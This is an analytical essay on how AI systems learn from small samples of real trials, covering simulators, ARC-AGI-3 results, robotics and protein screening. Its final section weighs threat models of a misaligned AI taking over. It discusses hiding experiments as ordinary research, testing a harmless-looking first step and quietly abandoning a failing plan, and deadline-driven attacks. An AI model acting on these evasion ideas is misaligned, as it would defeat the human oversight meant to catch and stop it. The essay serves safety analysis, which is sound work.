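A small sample can be useful well beyond the situation it came from if the simulator has a good structure. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) starts with a game in which two players each ask for an amount of money between 11 and 20. They receive what they ask for, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who does not think about the opponent asks for 20, someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18.

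Manning and Horton instructed a language model to reason different numbers of steps ahead, then used fewer than 200 real plays to choose the mixture of instructions that best matched what people did. This resembles fitting a few parameters in an agent-based model. In four new games with different number ranges, the mixture reduced prediction error by 53 to 73% compared with the same model without special instructions.

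The researchers also generated 883,320 more varied games, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. The calibrated agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the uncalibrated model did, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theory prediction. The small sample was useful in new games because the agents were based on a theory of how people reason. Agents given Myers-Briggs personality types instead sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the original game but failed in others.

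These tests covered only people's first move in each game. With more rounds, players would see what others do and adjust, as the goalkeeper does.

### Predicting the effect of an action

A planner usually wants to know how people will respond to something new, and a simulator that describes them well may still predict this badly. Suppose a leaflet raises real support for a proposal from 50% to 52%. One simulator predicts a rise from 50% to 60%, and another predicts a rise from 40% to 42%. The first is closer to people's real answers both before and after the leaflet, but only the second correctly predicts that the leaflet raises support by two percentage points.

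*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the effect of a treatment. Choosing the model or instructions that gave the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate.

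Park and colleagues also tested their simulated people in five experiments. With only demographic facts, the simulations typically overstated the effects by a factor of 8.2. Adding the interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9. The simulations were much better at ranking the five effects by size, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and real effects. Five experiments are too few to be sure this holds generally.

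The obvious remedy is to try the action on a few people and correct the simulation with the result. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) recommends weighing the value of such a pilot against its cost, but points out that a large enough pilot is an ordinary trial, to which the simulation adds nothing. Detecting a small effect may require a large pilot. Testing the leaflet that adds 2 percentage points would still take thousands of readers, because current simulations barely reduce the number of real people needed.

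### Which social quantities a small sample can fix

Small samples work best for estimating averages that already exist and do not change when people are asked about them, such as current support for the bus lane. A random sample of 100 people usually gives such a share to within 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within 5, whether the population is a town or a large country. A short interview can reveal a lot about one person's views. A small trial can also show the direction of a large effect, or estimate a few parameters in a well-tested theory of how people decide.

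Small samples are much less reliable for effects in places that did not take part, for events that depend on a few unusual people, and for reactions that begin only when a plan becomes large or visible. A supermarket chain that cuts the price of milk in one shop for a week can learn roughly how many more cartons its customers buy at the lower price. But the trial probably won't show whether rival chains would respond to a price cut in every shop, because they may not notice a cut in one shop or think it worth matching. The chain could look at how its rivals responded to earlier price cuts, if there were any. Otherwise it may have to cut prices everywhere to find out.

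## How well AI systems choose their own experiments

In most of the studies so far, people wrote the simulator, listed its unknown parameters, and either chose the trials or wrote the program that chose them. An AI working on its own plan would have to do all of this itself.

For the puck whose friction depends on its speed, an AI would have to estimate the friction, work out that it changes with speed, and recognise from a bad miss that its formula is wrong. Ordinary programs already estimate values well, and can pick informative trials, once someone has told them what to estimate. It is less obvious that an AI can find the right form for the formula or notice its own mistakes.

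### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small computer games, tests both. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player must rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents. Later levels combine rules that the player could have learned in earlier ones. The designers checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first, so luck is little help.

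The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can think for as long as it likes without penalty, so the test treats real trials as expensive and simulated ones as free. For each level, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median for people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. (An AI that beats the baseline earns a small, capped bonus.) If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%.

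The test stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts for one-fifteenth of the total and the last for a third. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, as slowly as the limit allows, would score about 0.27%. The four leading models scored about the same, between 0.1% and 0.5%, when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

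### From under 1% to 100%

By November, the best models scored close to 100% in an adapted set-up, but not in the standard one. In the standard set-up, a model keeps any notes it writes down but loses its private reasoning after each move. The adapted set-up preserves that reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. Neither set-up includes hints about the games.

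| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (presumed) |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November standard scores come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* for GPT-6.2 Astra and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) for Fable 5.2. The other two November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the set-up, presumably the adapted one because the standard score is lower.

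Memory explains much of the difference between the columns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the original settings, and 38.3% with two settings that let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without those settings, the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. An engineer who kept the results of each trial but forgot why they had run it would have the same trouble. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the adapted scores are probably a better guide to how a model performs in use, though the standard scores are better for comparing models from different companies.

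In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

The action count doesn't separate exploring from carrying out the solution, though. Suppose a person spends 10 moves learning how a level works and 20 finishing it. A model that also explores for 10 moves but finds a 5-move solution takes half as many moves in total, without choosing better experiments. The result does show that the model needed very little exploration, since exploring and finishing together usually took it fewer moves than a typical person.

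### Winning with a wrong theory

The models that failed earlier in the year had often observed the game correctly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays, including the models' reasoning, from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that it should combine these actions, rotating the container and then pouring, to copy a pattern shown on the screen.

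Both models also explained new games as versions of old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. Relating a new system to a familiar one had helped the engineers with the stuck drawer, but it saves trials only when the two really are alike.

In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for the plan to work anyway. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept its old theory and never recovered. Success at a task can therefore mislead in the same way as a good fit to calibration data.

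GPT-5.5 was more likely to come up with the right idea, but it kept considering other explanations and did not turn the idea into a plan.

The newest models must have largely overcome these problems, at least in these games. A theory that works only on the first level can't lead to a score near 100%, because the later levels count for most of the score.

But the games make a wrong theory unusually easy to detect. ARC Prize notes that the rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one failed prediction proves that the model's picture of the game is wrong. On the puck table, a small miss could have been measurement error. The games also let a player restart after a mistake, and the designers have confirmed that ordinary people can solve every one, while a problem involving a real system may have no solution that people can find. Benchmark results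 are also weak evidence of how well a model can estimate values such as friction from noisy data.

Practice on similar games may account for some of the rise. The ARC Prize Foundation warned at the launch that developers could generate large numbers of such games artificially and train models on them. It keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such training but can't rule it out. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a system that looks nothing like a grid of coloured squares.

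### Simulators that models write for themselves

GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own simulators when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, a separate set-up where it could write and execute code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, then added a model of how the patrols moved. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is the calibration loop from the start of the report, except that the AI decided what the simulator should contain and added missing causes as it encountered them.

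Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said he felt vindicated to see a model build them, but that the key question was how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Weaker models can do much better if people do part of the work. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes Sarbloh, a system built around an openly available language model running on a single graphics processor. A hand-written program first analyses the grid and outputs as fact whatever it can calculate, such as which areas are connected and which shapes are symmetrical. It then guesses what each object is for, and attaches to each guess the action that would test it with the least effort.

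Banwait tried the program on 23 games that had not been used to design it. It reconstructed the grids perfectly, but its guesses about what objects do, made from a single picture, were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so it needed to test them. Testing a wrong guess should take about one action, while an agent that treats the guess as fact can waste hundreds.

Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the hidden games of a public competition, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first stage. The two entries used different language models, so the hand-written program may not explain the whole difference in scores.

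Banwait argues that the main obstacle is perception and not planning. In a small test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game with the grid presented in different ways:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as a list of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture of the grid | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of its layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to write search programs | 6 |

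People needed about 10. Banwait ran this only once, on one easy level, so the exact numbers mean little. The ARC Prize Foundation draws a different conclusion from its own tests, that these models could perceive the games well enough but lacked a way of approaching them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help and 97.1% with a strategy researchers had written for it, even though the game's frames were still in the usual format. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the help.

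Both explanations may be right, for different games. Either way, people supplied something the model lacked, and the number of real trials fell sharply once they did. GPT-6 Astra needed neither a perception program nor a written strategy in the adapted set-up.

### Who calibrates the physical simulators

Recent work on physical robots gives less evidence of this independence, because people still do most of the calibration. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of a robot's workspace to compare six robot policies without repeating every test on the hardware. They scanned the objects, matched the cameras and the robot's geometry, and guided the robot by hand through 3,525 real runs. A program replayed the runs in simulation, and when a replay failed, it shifted the objects' starting positions slightly and tried again. Vision-language models (AI models that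 interpret images and text) were used only to pick the better performance from pairs of simulated videos, and they agreed with human judges 91.9% of the time.

The simulator ranked the six policies in the same overall order as the real robot did. Its success rates differed from the real ones by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, which is oddly close given that each real rate came from 20 trials. With that many independent trials, chance alone would typically produce gaps of about 9 points for the three better policies, even if the simulator were perfect. The ranking is therefore safer to rely on than the close match in success rates.

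In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a policy for a mobile two-armed robot entirely on simulated data. Before generating the data, they calibrated the simulator with a procedure they designed, which matched the movements of the robot's joints and grippers. They also wrote the basic skills, such as grasping and pouring, that a program combined into about 200,000 simulated runs.

A policy trained in a calibrated simulator completed an average of 54.4% of the steps in real kitchen tasks, outperforming a rival tuned on 50 real demonstrations of each task. With 200 demonstrations, the rival completed 67.8% in the kitchen where the researchers had collected them, but only 21.3% in a pantry. The simulator thus replaced many real demonstrations. But people had calibrated it beforehand, and the AI had no part in deciding which parameters were unknown or how to measure them.

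### Protein designs and screening

An AI can sometimes get useful results from a small batch of real tests without calibrating anything. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins to bind particular target molecules. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

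If each design independently has an 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of including at least one success, and a batch of 26 has a 95% chance. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance would require about 3,000 designs. The models' predictions were wrong most of the time, but they reduced the search to a size a laboratory can easily handle.

This is screening, which differs from system identification. The laboratory test separates the good designs from the bad, so the models don't have to predict their own errors, and nobody has to adjust a simulator to match the results or find out why a design failed. Researchers could use the failures to improve the next batch, but a screen can succeed without that step.

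Screening requires trials that are cheap and can fail harmlessly. With an 11% chance of success per launch, NASA would have expected to lose about eight rockets before the X-43A flew successfully.

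## Would a misaligned AI need long, visible trial and error?

NASA could lose its first X-43A rocket and try again because nobody wanted to stop the second flight. People would certainly want to stop a misaligned AI from making a second attempt at a harmful plan, and if the AI needed many attempts, they would have many chances. The optimists' argument has five premises:

1. An ambitious plan depends on facts that are absent from existing data.
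2. The AI can learn those facts only by attempting the plan, or large parts of it.
3. Most early attempts fail.
4. People notice the failures and understand what they mean.
5. People respond in time.

Two writers make most of this case, though neither sets it out as a list. In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky mainly defends the first three premises. He argues that an AI, however intelligent, could not skip the laboratory work behind a new technology and would need humans to do it. He expects an AI to depend on people for at least 30 years. He is optimistic only about the timing, since he forecasts that the AI eventually wins.

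The case for the last three premises comes largely from titotal's *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) and other essays. Titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, expects early human-level AIs to have serious flaws outside the fields they were built for, much as the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without playing any worse. On this view, developers will fix the flaws that spoil an AI's ordinary work, but nobody will debug its ability to take over the world. Some of these AIs would therefore attempt a takeover too early, fail, and put everyone on alert.

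### Facts that nobody has recorded

An AI that has read every physics textbook still can't calculate everything it might want to know. titotal gives the example of a material's band gap, a range of energies its electrons cannot have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. The exact equation is well known, but storing its solution for common salt, which has 28 electrons in its basic unit, would take more numbers than there are atoms in the universe, even on a coarse grid.

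Physicists use approximations instead. One fast method often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A slower method is much more accurate but is still off by 8% for diamond, and it would take about two years to do a calculation that the fast method finishes in 16 hours.

Other facts cannot be calculated because nothing in the data depends on them. In another of titotal's examples, an AI chats with someone for a week and then gets one guess at their password, which is the name of their first cat. A stranger named the cat, so even a perfect model of the person's mind would not reveal the answer.

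These examples support the first premise but not the second. A laboratory with a sample of the material can measure its band gap, and the AI could ask about the cat, in both cases without attempting a larger plan.

Sokolsky supports the first premise with historical examples. Engineers can work very fast when they build on earlier work, as when Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. New kinds of technology take much longer. Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to the first mass-produced aeroplane.

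Vaccines made from messenger RNA appear on both of his lists. They took 36 years to get from the first synthesis to mass production, but Moderna made its first batch against COVID only 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. Researchers had spent the 36 years working out how such vaccines could work at all, which is like finding a simulator's structure. Adapting the method to a new virus was more like setting a parameter. (Testing whether the vaccine worked then took most of the rest of 2020.)

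Calendar time is a poor measure of how many trials a technology needs, though. A commenter on Sokolsky's essay pointed out that some of his examples, such as the submarine, went through long periods when hardly anyone worked on them.

The first premise is therefore most convincing for plans that need new technology. Sokolsky accepts that some destructive plans don't need any, but he thinks an AI would only somewhat increase dangers that people can already create. The same commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI might hide better than a human group and might lack the wish to stay alive that restrains most people.

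### What practice is for

Thane Ruthenis disputes the second premise in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, arguing that the structure of an environment, together with a goal, is always enough to work out which actions will succeed. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game. On this view, practice is useful only for what it reveals about the structure, so anyone who can learn the structure another way does not need practice.

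Working out a good strategy takes effort even when all the rules are known. Chess players have to practise, and chess programs become strong by playing themselves millions of times. But a program can practise inside a computer, where nobody sees it lose. The need for practice protects people only when the AI doesn't know the rules, or when simulating them takes too long.

In most real problems, the rules are at least partly unknown. Ruthenis accepts this and agrees that practice is often the most efficient way to learn them. One commenter complained that the essay named no major technology developed without practical experience. Ruthenis replied that engineers could in principle get a rocket right on the first try by doing small experiments, some of which would not involve rockets. They rarely work this way because it would cost too much.

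Historical examples only partly support this reply. The Wright brothers tested model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and their powered aeroplane flew at the second attempt. But they had also practised something close to the task itself by making hundreds of glides. The X-43A's engineers had wind-tunnel data too, but they lost their first rocket.

Another critic argued that no AI, however intelligent, could play an unfamiliar pinball machine expertly after seeing only a photograph, because every table has slight irregularities and worn bumpers. But the critic conceded that the AI would not need the thousands of games that a person plays. It might be enough to film the ball crossing the table in several directions and hitting the bumpers at various speeds and angles. Ruthenis answered that this was the essay's main point, since the AI could learn the table's structure from such measurements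 without practicing the game.

Ruthenis and the critic agreed that an AI would need information about the table, but disagreed about how much of the information needed for new technology is already available. Ruthenis thought that existing data might contain nearly all of it, and cited AlphaFold, a program that learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data that biologists already had. The critic thought that simulating very small structures takes too much computation, so an AI would have to build and measure some of them, and could then predict many others from those measurements. The critic saw the remaining dispute as whether an AI could compress 500 years of research into 5 weeks or only into 50 years.

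But measuring the table would not make a long game predictable. Suppose each bounce off a round bumper makes an error in the ball's position five times larger. An error of 0.1 millimetres grows to about 6 centimetres after four bounces, more than twice the width of the ball. Measuring the starting position 25 times more precisely would make only two more bounces predictable. Expert players avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that brings it back to the flippers. This gives errors little time to grow, and the players correct the remaining ones as they go.

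The robotics experiments support Ruthenis in cases where engineers already had a nearly correct simulator. ASID and SPI-Active, for example, replaced practice at the task with one or two informative runs. A new technology usually has no such simulator. Without one, a plan can fail after any number of gentle trials, as the puck whose friction changed with speed shows. So system identification weakens the second premise for familiar systems in familiar conditions, but much less for the new technologies that Sokolsky has in mind.

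### Skills that AIs have not practised

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a recent version of the second premise. He argues against the idea that an AI could become superhuman at everything by improving itself inside a data centre. In his view, AIs become good at what they get to practise, and for most jobs the written record contains descriptions and advice but no examples of the work itself. He compares learning a job from this material to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

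Reed doesn't think learning more from each example would solve this, because many tasks have no examples. Simulation would not solve it either, because the answers depend on what customers, voters or opponents will do, which they may not have decided yet. He often spends weeks planning for a twelve-hour board game, and his plans are useless within about five minutes.

In ARC-AGI-3, the best models now solve unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which is evidence against the general claim that AIs need long practice. But those games have fixed rules and no crowd of people reacting to the player. The evidence better supports Reed's point about people, since even ten large trials of Opower's energy-saving letter poorly predicted its average effect elsewhere.

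Reed concludes that AIs will have to learn most skills by working throughout the economy. If so, an isolated AI would lack the experience needed for an ambitious plan, but one that companies used everywhere might gain much of it on the job.

### Ten steps in a row

Ambitious plans usually have many steps, and small chances of failure add up. If a plan has n independent steps that each work with probability p, the whole plan works with probability pⁿ. With ten steps that each work 80% of the time, the plan works only about 11% of the time.

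Recovery changes this a great deal. Suppose the AI can repeat a failed step once, with the same chance of success, provided that the failure did no lasting damage and did not give the plan away. If a share r of failures are recoverable in this sense, each step's chance of success rises to

p + r · (1 − p) · p.

The table shows the chance that all ten steps work.

| Chance that a step works first time | No recovery | Half of failures recoverable | All failures recoverable |
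|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

A planner that can recover from every failure and whose steps work 80% of the time does better than one whose steps work 95% of the time but that can't recover from any failure. But a planner may have few chances to recover if people are trying to stop its plan.

The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose they all rely on one simulator, which has an 80% chance of being good. Each step works 95% of the time if the simulator is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. Each step still works 80% of the time on average, but the chance that all ten work is 48%, compared with 11% if the steps were independent, because failures tend to occur together.

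This kind of dependence also makes the first step informative. If it works, the chance that the simulator is good rises from 80% to 95%, and if it fails, the chance drops to 20%. An AI could therefore start with a step that looks harmless and give up the plan if that step failed, without anyone having seen the plan.

Dependence can also work against the planner, as it did when small errors combined in the X-43A's models. Suppose the first step has a 95% chance of working, but each step takes the situation a little further from what the simulator covers, lowering the next step's chance by two percentage points. The chance that all ten steps work is then 22%, compared with 60% if each had a 95% chance.

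An AI would have to estimate these probabilities. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than 1% of the time, it would need 299 successes in a row. An AI that insisted on near-certainty might therefore need the long practice that optimists expect, unless theory or existing records could replace most of it.

The third premise is thus plausible for long plans with unreliable steps and little chance of recovery, but it quickly becomes less plausible as the steps become more reliable. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, nine out of ten first attempts would succeed even without recovery, and those attempts would involve no failure for anyone to notice.

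The same arithmetic applies to the optimists' argument. If each of its five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Someone can therefore find each premise likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. A false premise wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster, though, because an AI's plan can fail even if no one notices or responds.

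### Backflips and deadlines

A careful AI might avoid unreliable steps. titotal argued that even an AI that had read every manual on backflips could not expect a robot body to do one on the first try. A commenter replied that the AI would know this, and would either choose a plan without backflips or find an innocent reason for people to train it to do them.

In answer, titotal agreed that gradually gaining wealth and influence through a company or a small country was much more likely to work than a sudden strike with a new technology. But titotal still expected an early AI to fail, because such a plan has many steps and involves many unpredictable people. Some steps would be backflips, because the AI would have no data to practise on. For example, titotal pointed out that there is no training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

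Another commenter thought that a patient AI could put off every risky step until it had improved enough to manage it. titotal considered waiting risky too, because people might discover the AI or replace it, or a rival AI with different goals might act first. How cautious an AI can be therefore depends on how long it expects to have. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might try a plan with an 11% chance of success, while one with decades ahead of it would have no reason to.

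titotal's 2024 essay uses a simple simulation to show how such deadlines could produce early failures. It has 1,000 misaligned AIs, each estimating how many years of preparation it needs before it can win. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 2 years, and each AI attacks when its own estimate runs out. The first attack typically comes after only 3.8 years, because the most overconfident AI always goes first. With 10 AIs, it comes after about 7.5 years.

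titotal stresses that the numbers are only illustrative. The result also depends on the AIs making independent mistakes, which seems doubtful if many of them are copies of a few models. If the AIs shared the errors behind nine-tenths of the variance in their estimates, the first attack would typically come after about 8 years, even with 1,000 of them. It would still be early, but by then the AI might be much closer to ready.

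### Practice in plain sight

The fourth premise requires people to understand the failures as well as see them. A commenter in the discussion *We will be around in 30 years* argued that an AI would have to run a great many physical experiments undetected, which sounds very hard. But the AI would have to hide the experiments only if people would object to them.

In Sokolsky's own forecast, the AI spends decades persuading people to let it run complex experiments and take over supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards. Everyone can see the experiments, including the ones that fail, but they look like ordinary research. One commenter agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major technology, and thought that secrecy could slow it down badly while human cooperation would speed it up. An AI that could pass off its experiments as useful work would have little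 reason to hide them.

Companies would provide some of this practice anyway. Another commenter, replying to titotal, listed skills that developers will want their AIs to have for commercial reasons, such as strategic planning, persuading people, research, and running large organisations. These overlap with the skills an AI would need to gain power, but ordinary work offers little practice at acting against determined opposition or keeping a large secret. Those parts of a plan seem most likely to require long, suspicious practice.

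Even strange behaviour can go unrecognised, as the AI's false tip to the Philadelphia police did. But an attack that killed people would be much harder to overlook, and most of titotal's warnings are of that kind.

### After a warning

The fifth premise depends on how people react, and both sides cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. titotal notes that they killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of extra airport security, and expects an AI that deliberately killed people to provoke an even stronger reaction. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the United States also responded by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares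 think an AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on dangerous research, but only if people in government had already prepared for it.

They expect most warnings to be unclear. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, and the AIs that fail visibly will mostly be the weaker ones. If an AI was too stupid to notice that someone was misusing it, for example, its developer could conveniently argue that the remedy was a more intelligent AI.

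Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would learn enough from a failure to prevent the next one. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the fire's probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

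Their other main example is COVID. Whether or not the pandemic began in a laboratory, it drew the world's attention to the danger of research that makes viruses more harmful. In August 2025, they wrote that such research was continuing largely without restriction.

These cases suggest that a frightening event is likely to provoke a strong reaction, but that the reaction may not address the cause. The fifth premise requires more than this, though such a reaction could still help, since a government that shut down an AI for the wrong reason would still have stopped it. Optimists also don't need a perfect response to the first warning if several come, and titotal expects a series of failed attacks, each followed by tighter controls. But a second or third warning is much less likely if AIs improve quickly between attempts.

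### People face a first try too

An AI's developers also have a calibration problem. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over. They then have to predict how it, or a more capable successor, will behave when it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would abuse real power over a country by making him the pretend dictator of a town. Even if he would, he might behave perfectly while the townspeople could still throw him out.

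Anyone who doubts that an AI could carry out a complicated plan on the first try should therefore also doubt that people can make a powerful AI safe on the first try. Ruthenis argues, conversely, that if careful study can replace practice for an AI, people should also be able to solve AI safety before they build a dangerous AI.

But the two problems are not equally hard. An AI planning to act in the world can measure it as it is now, while developers can't test an AI that doesn't exist yet. On the other hand, people can openly test their safety methods on weak AIs as often as they like and survive the failures, whereas a misaligned AI can repeat its trials only while they look harmless.
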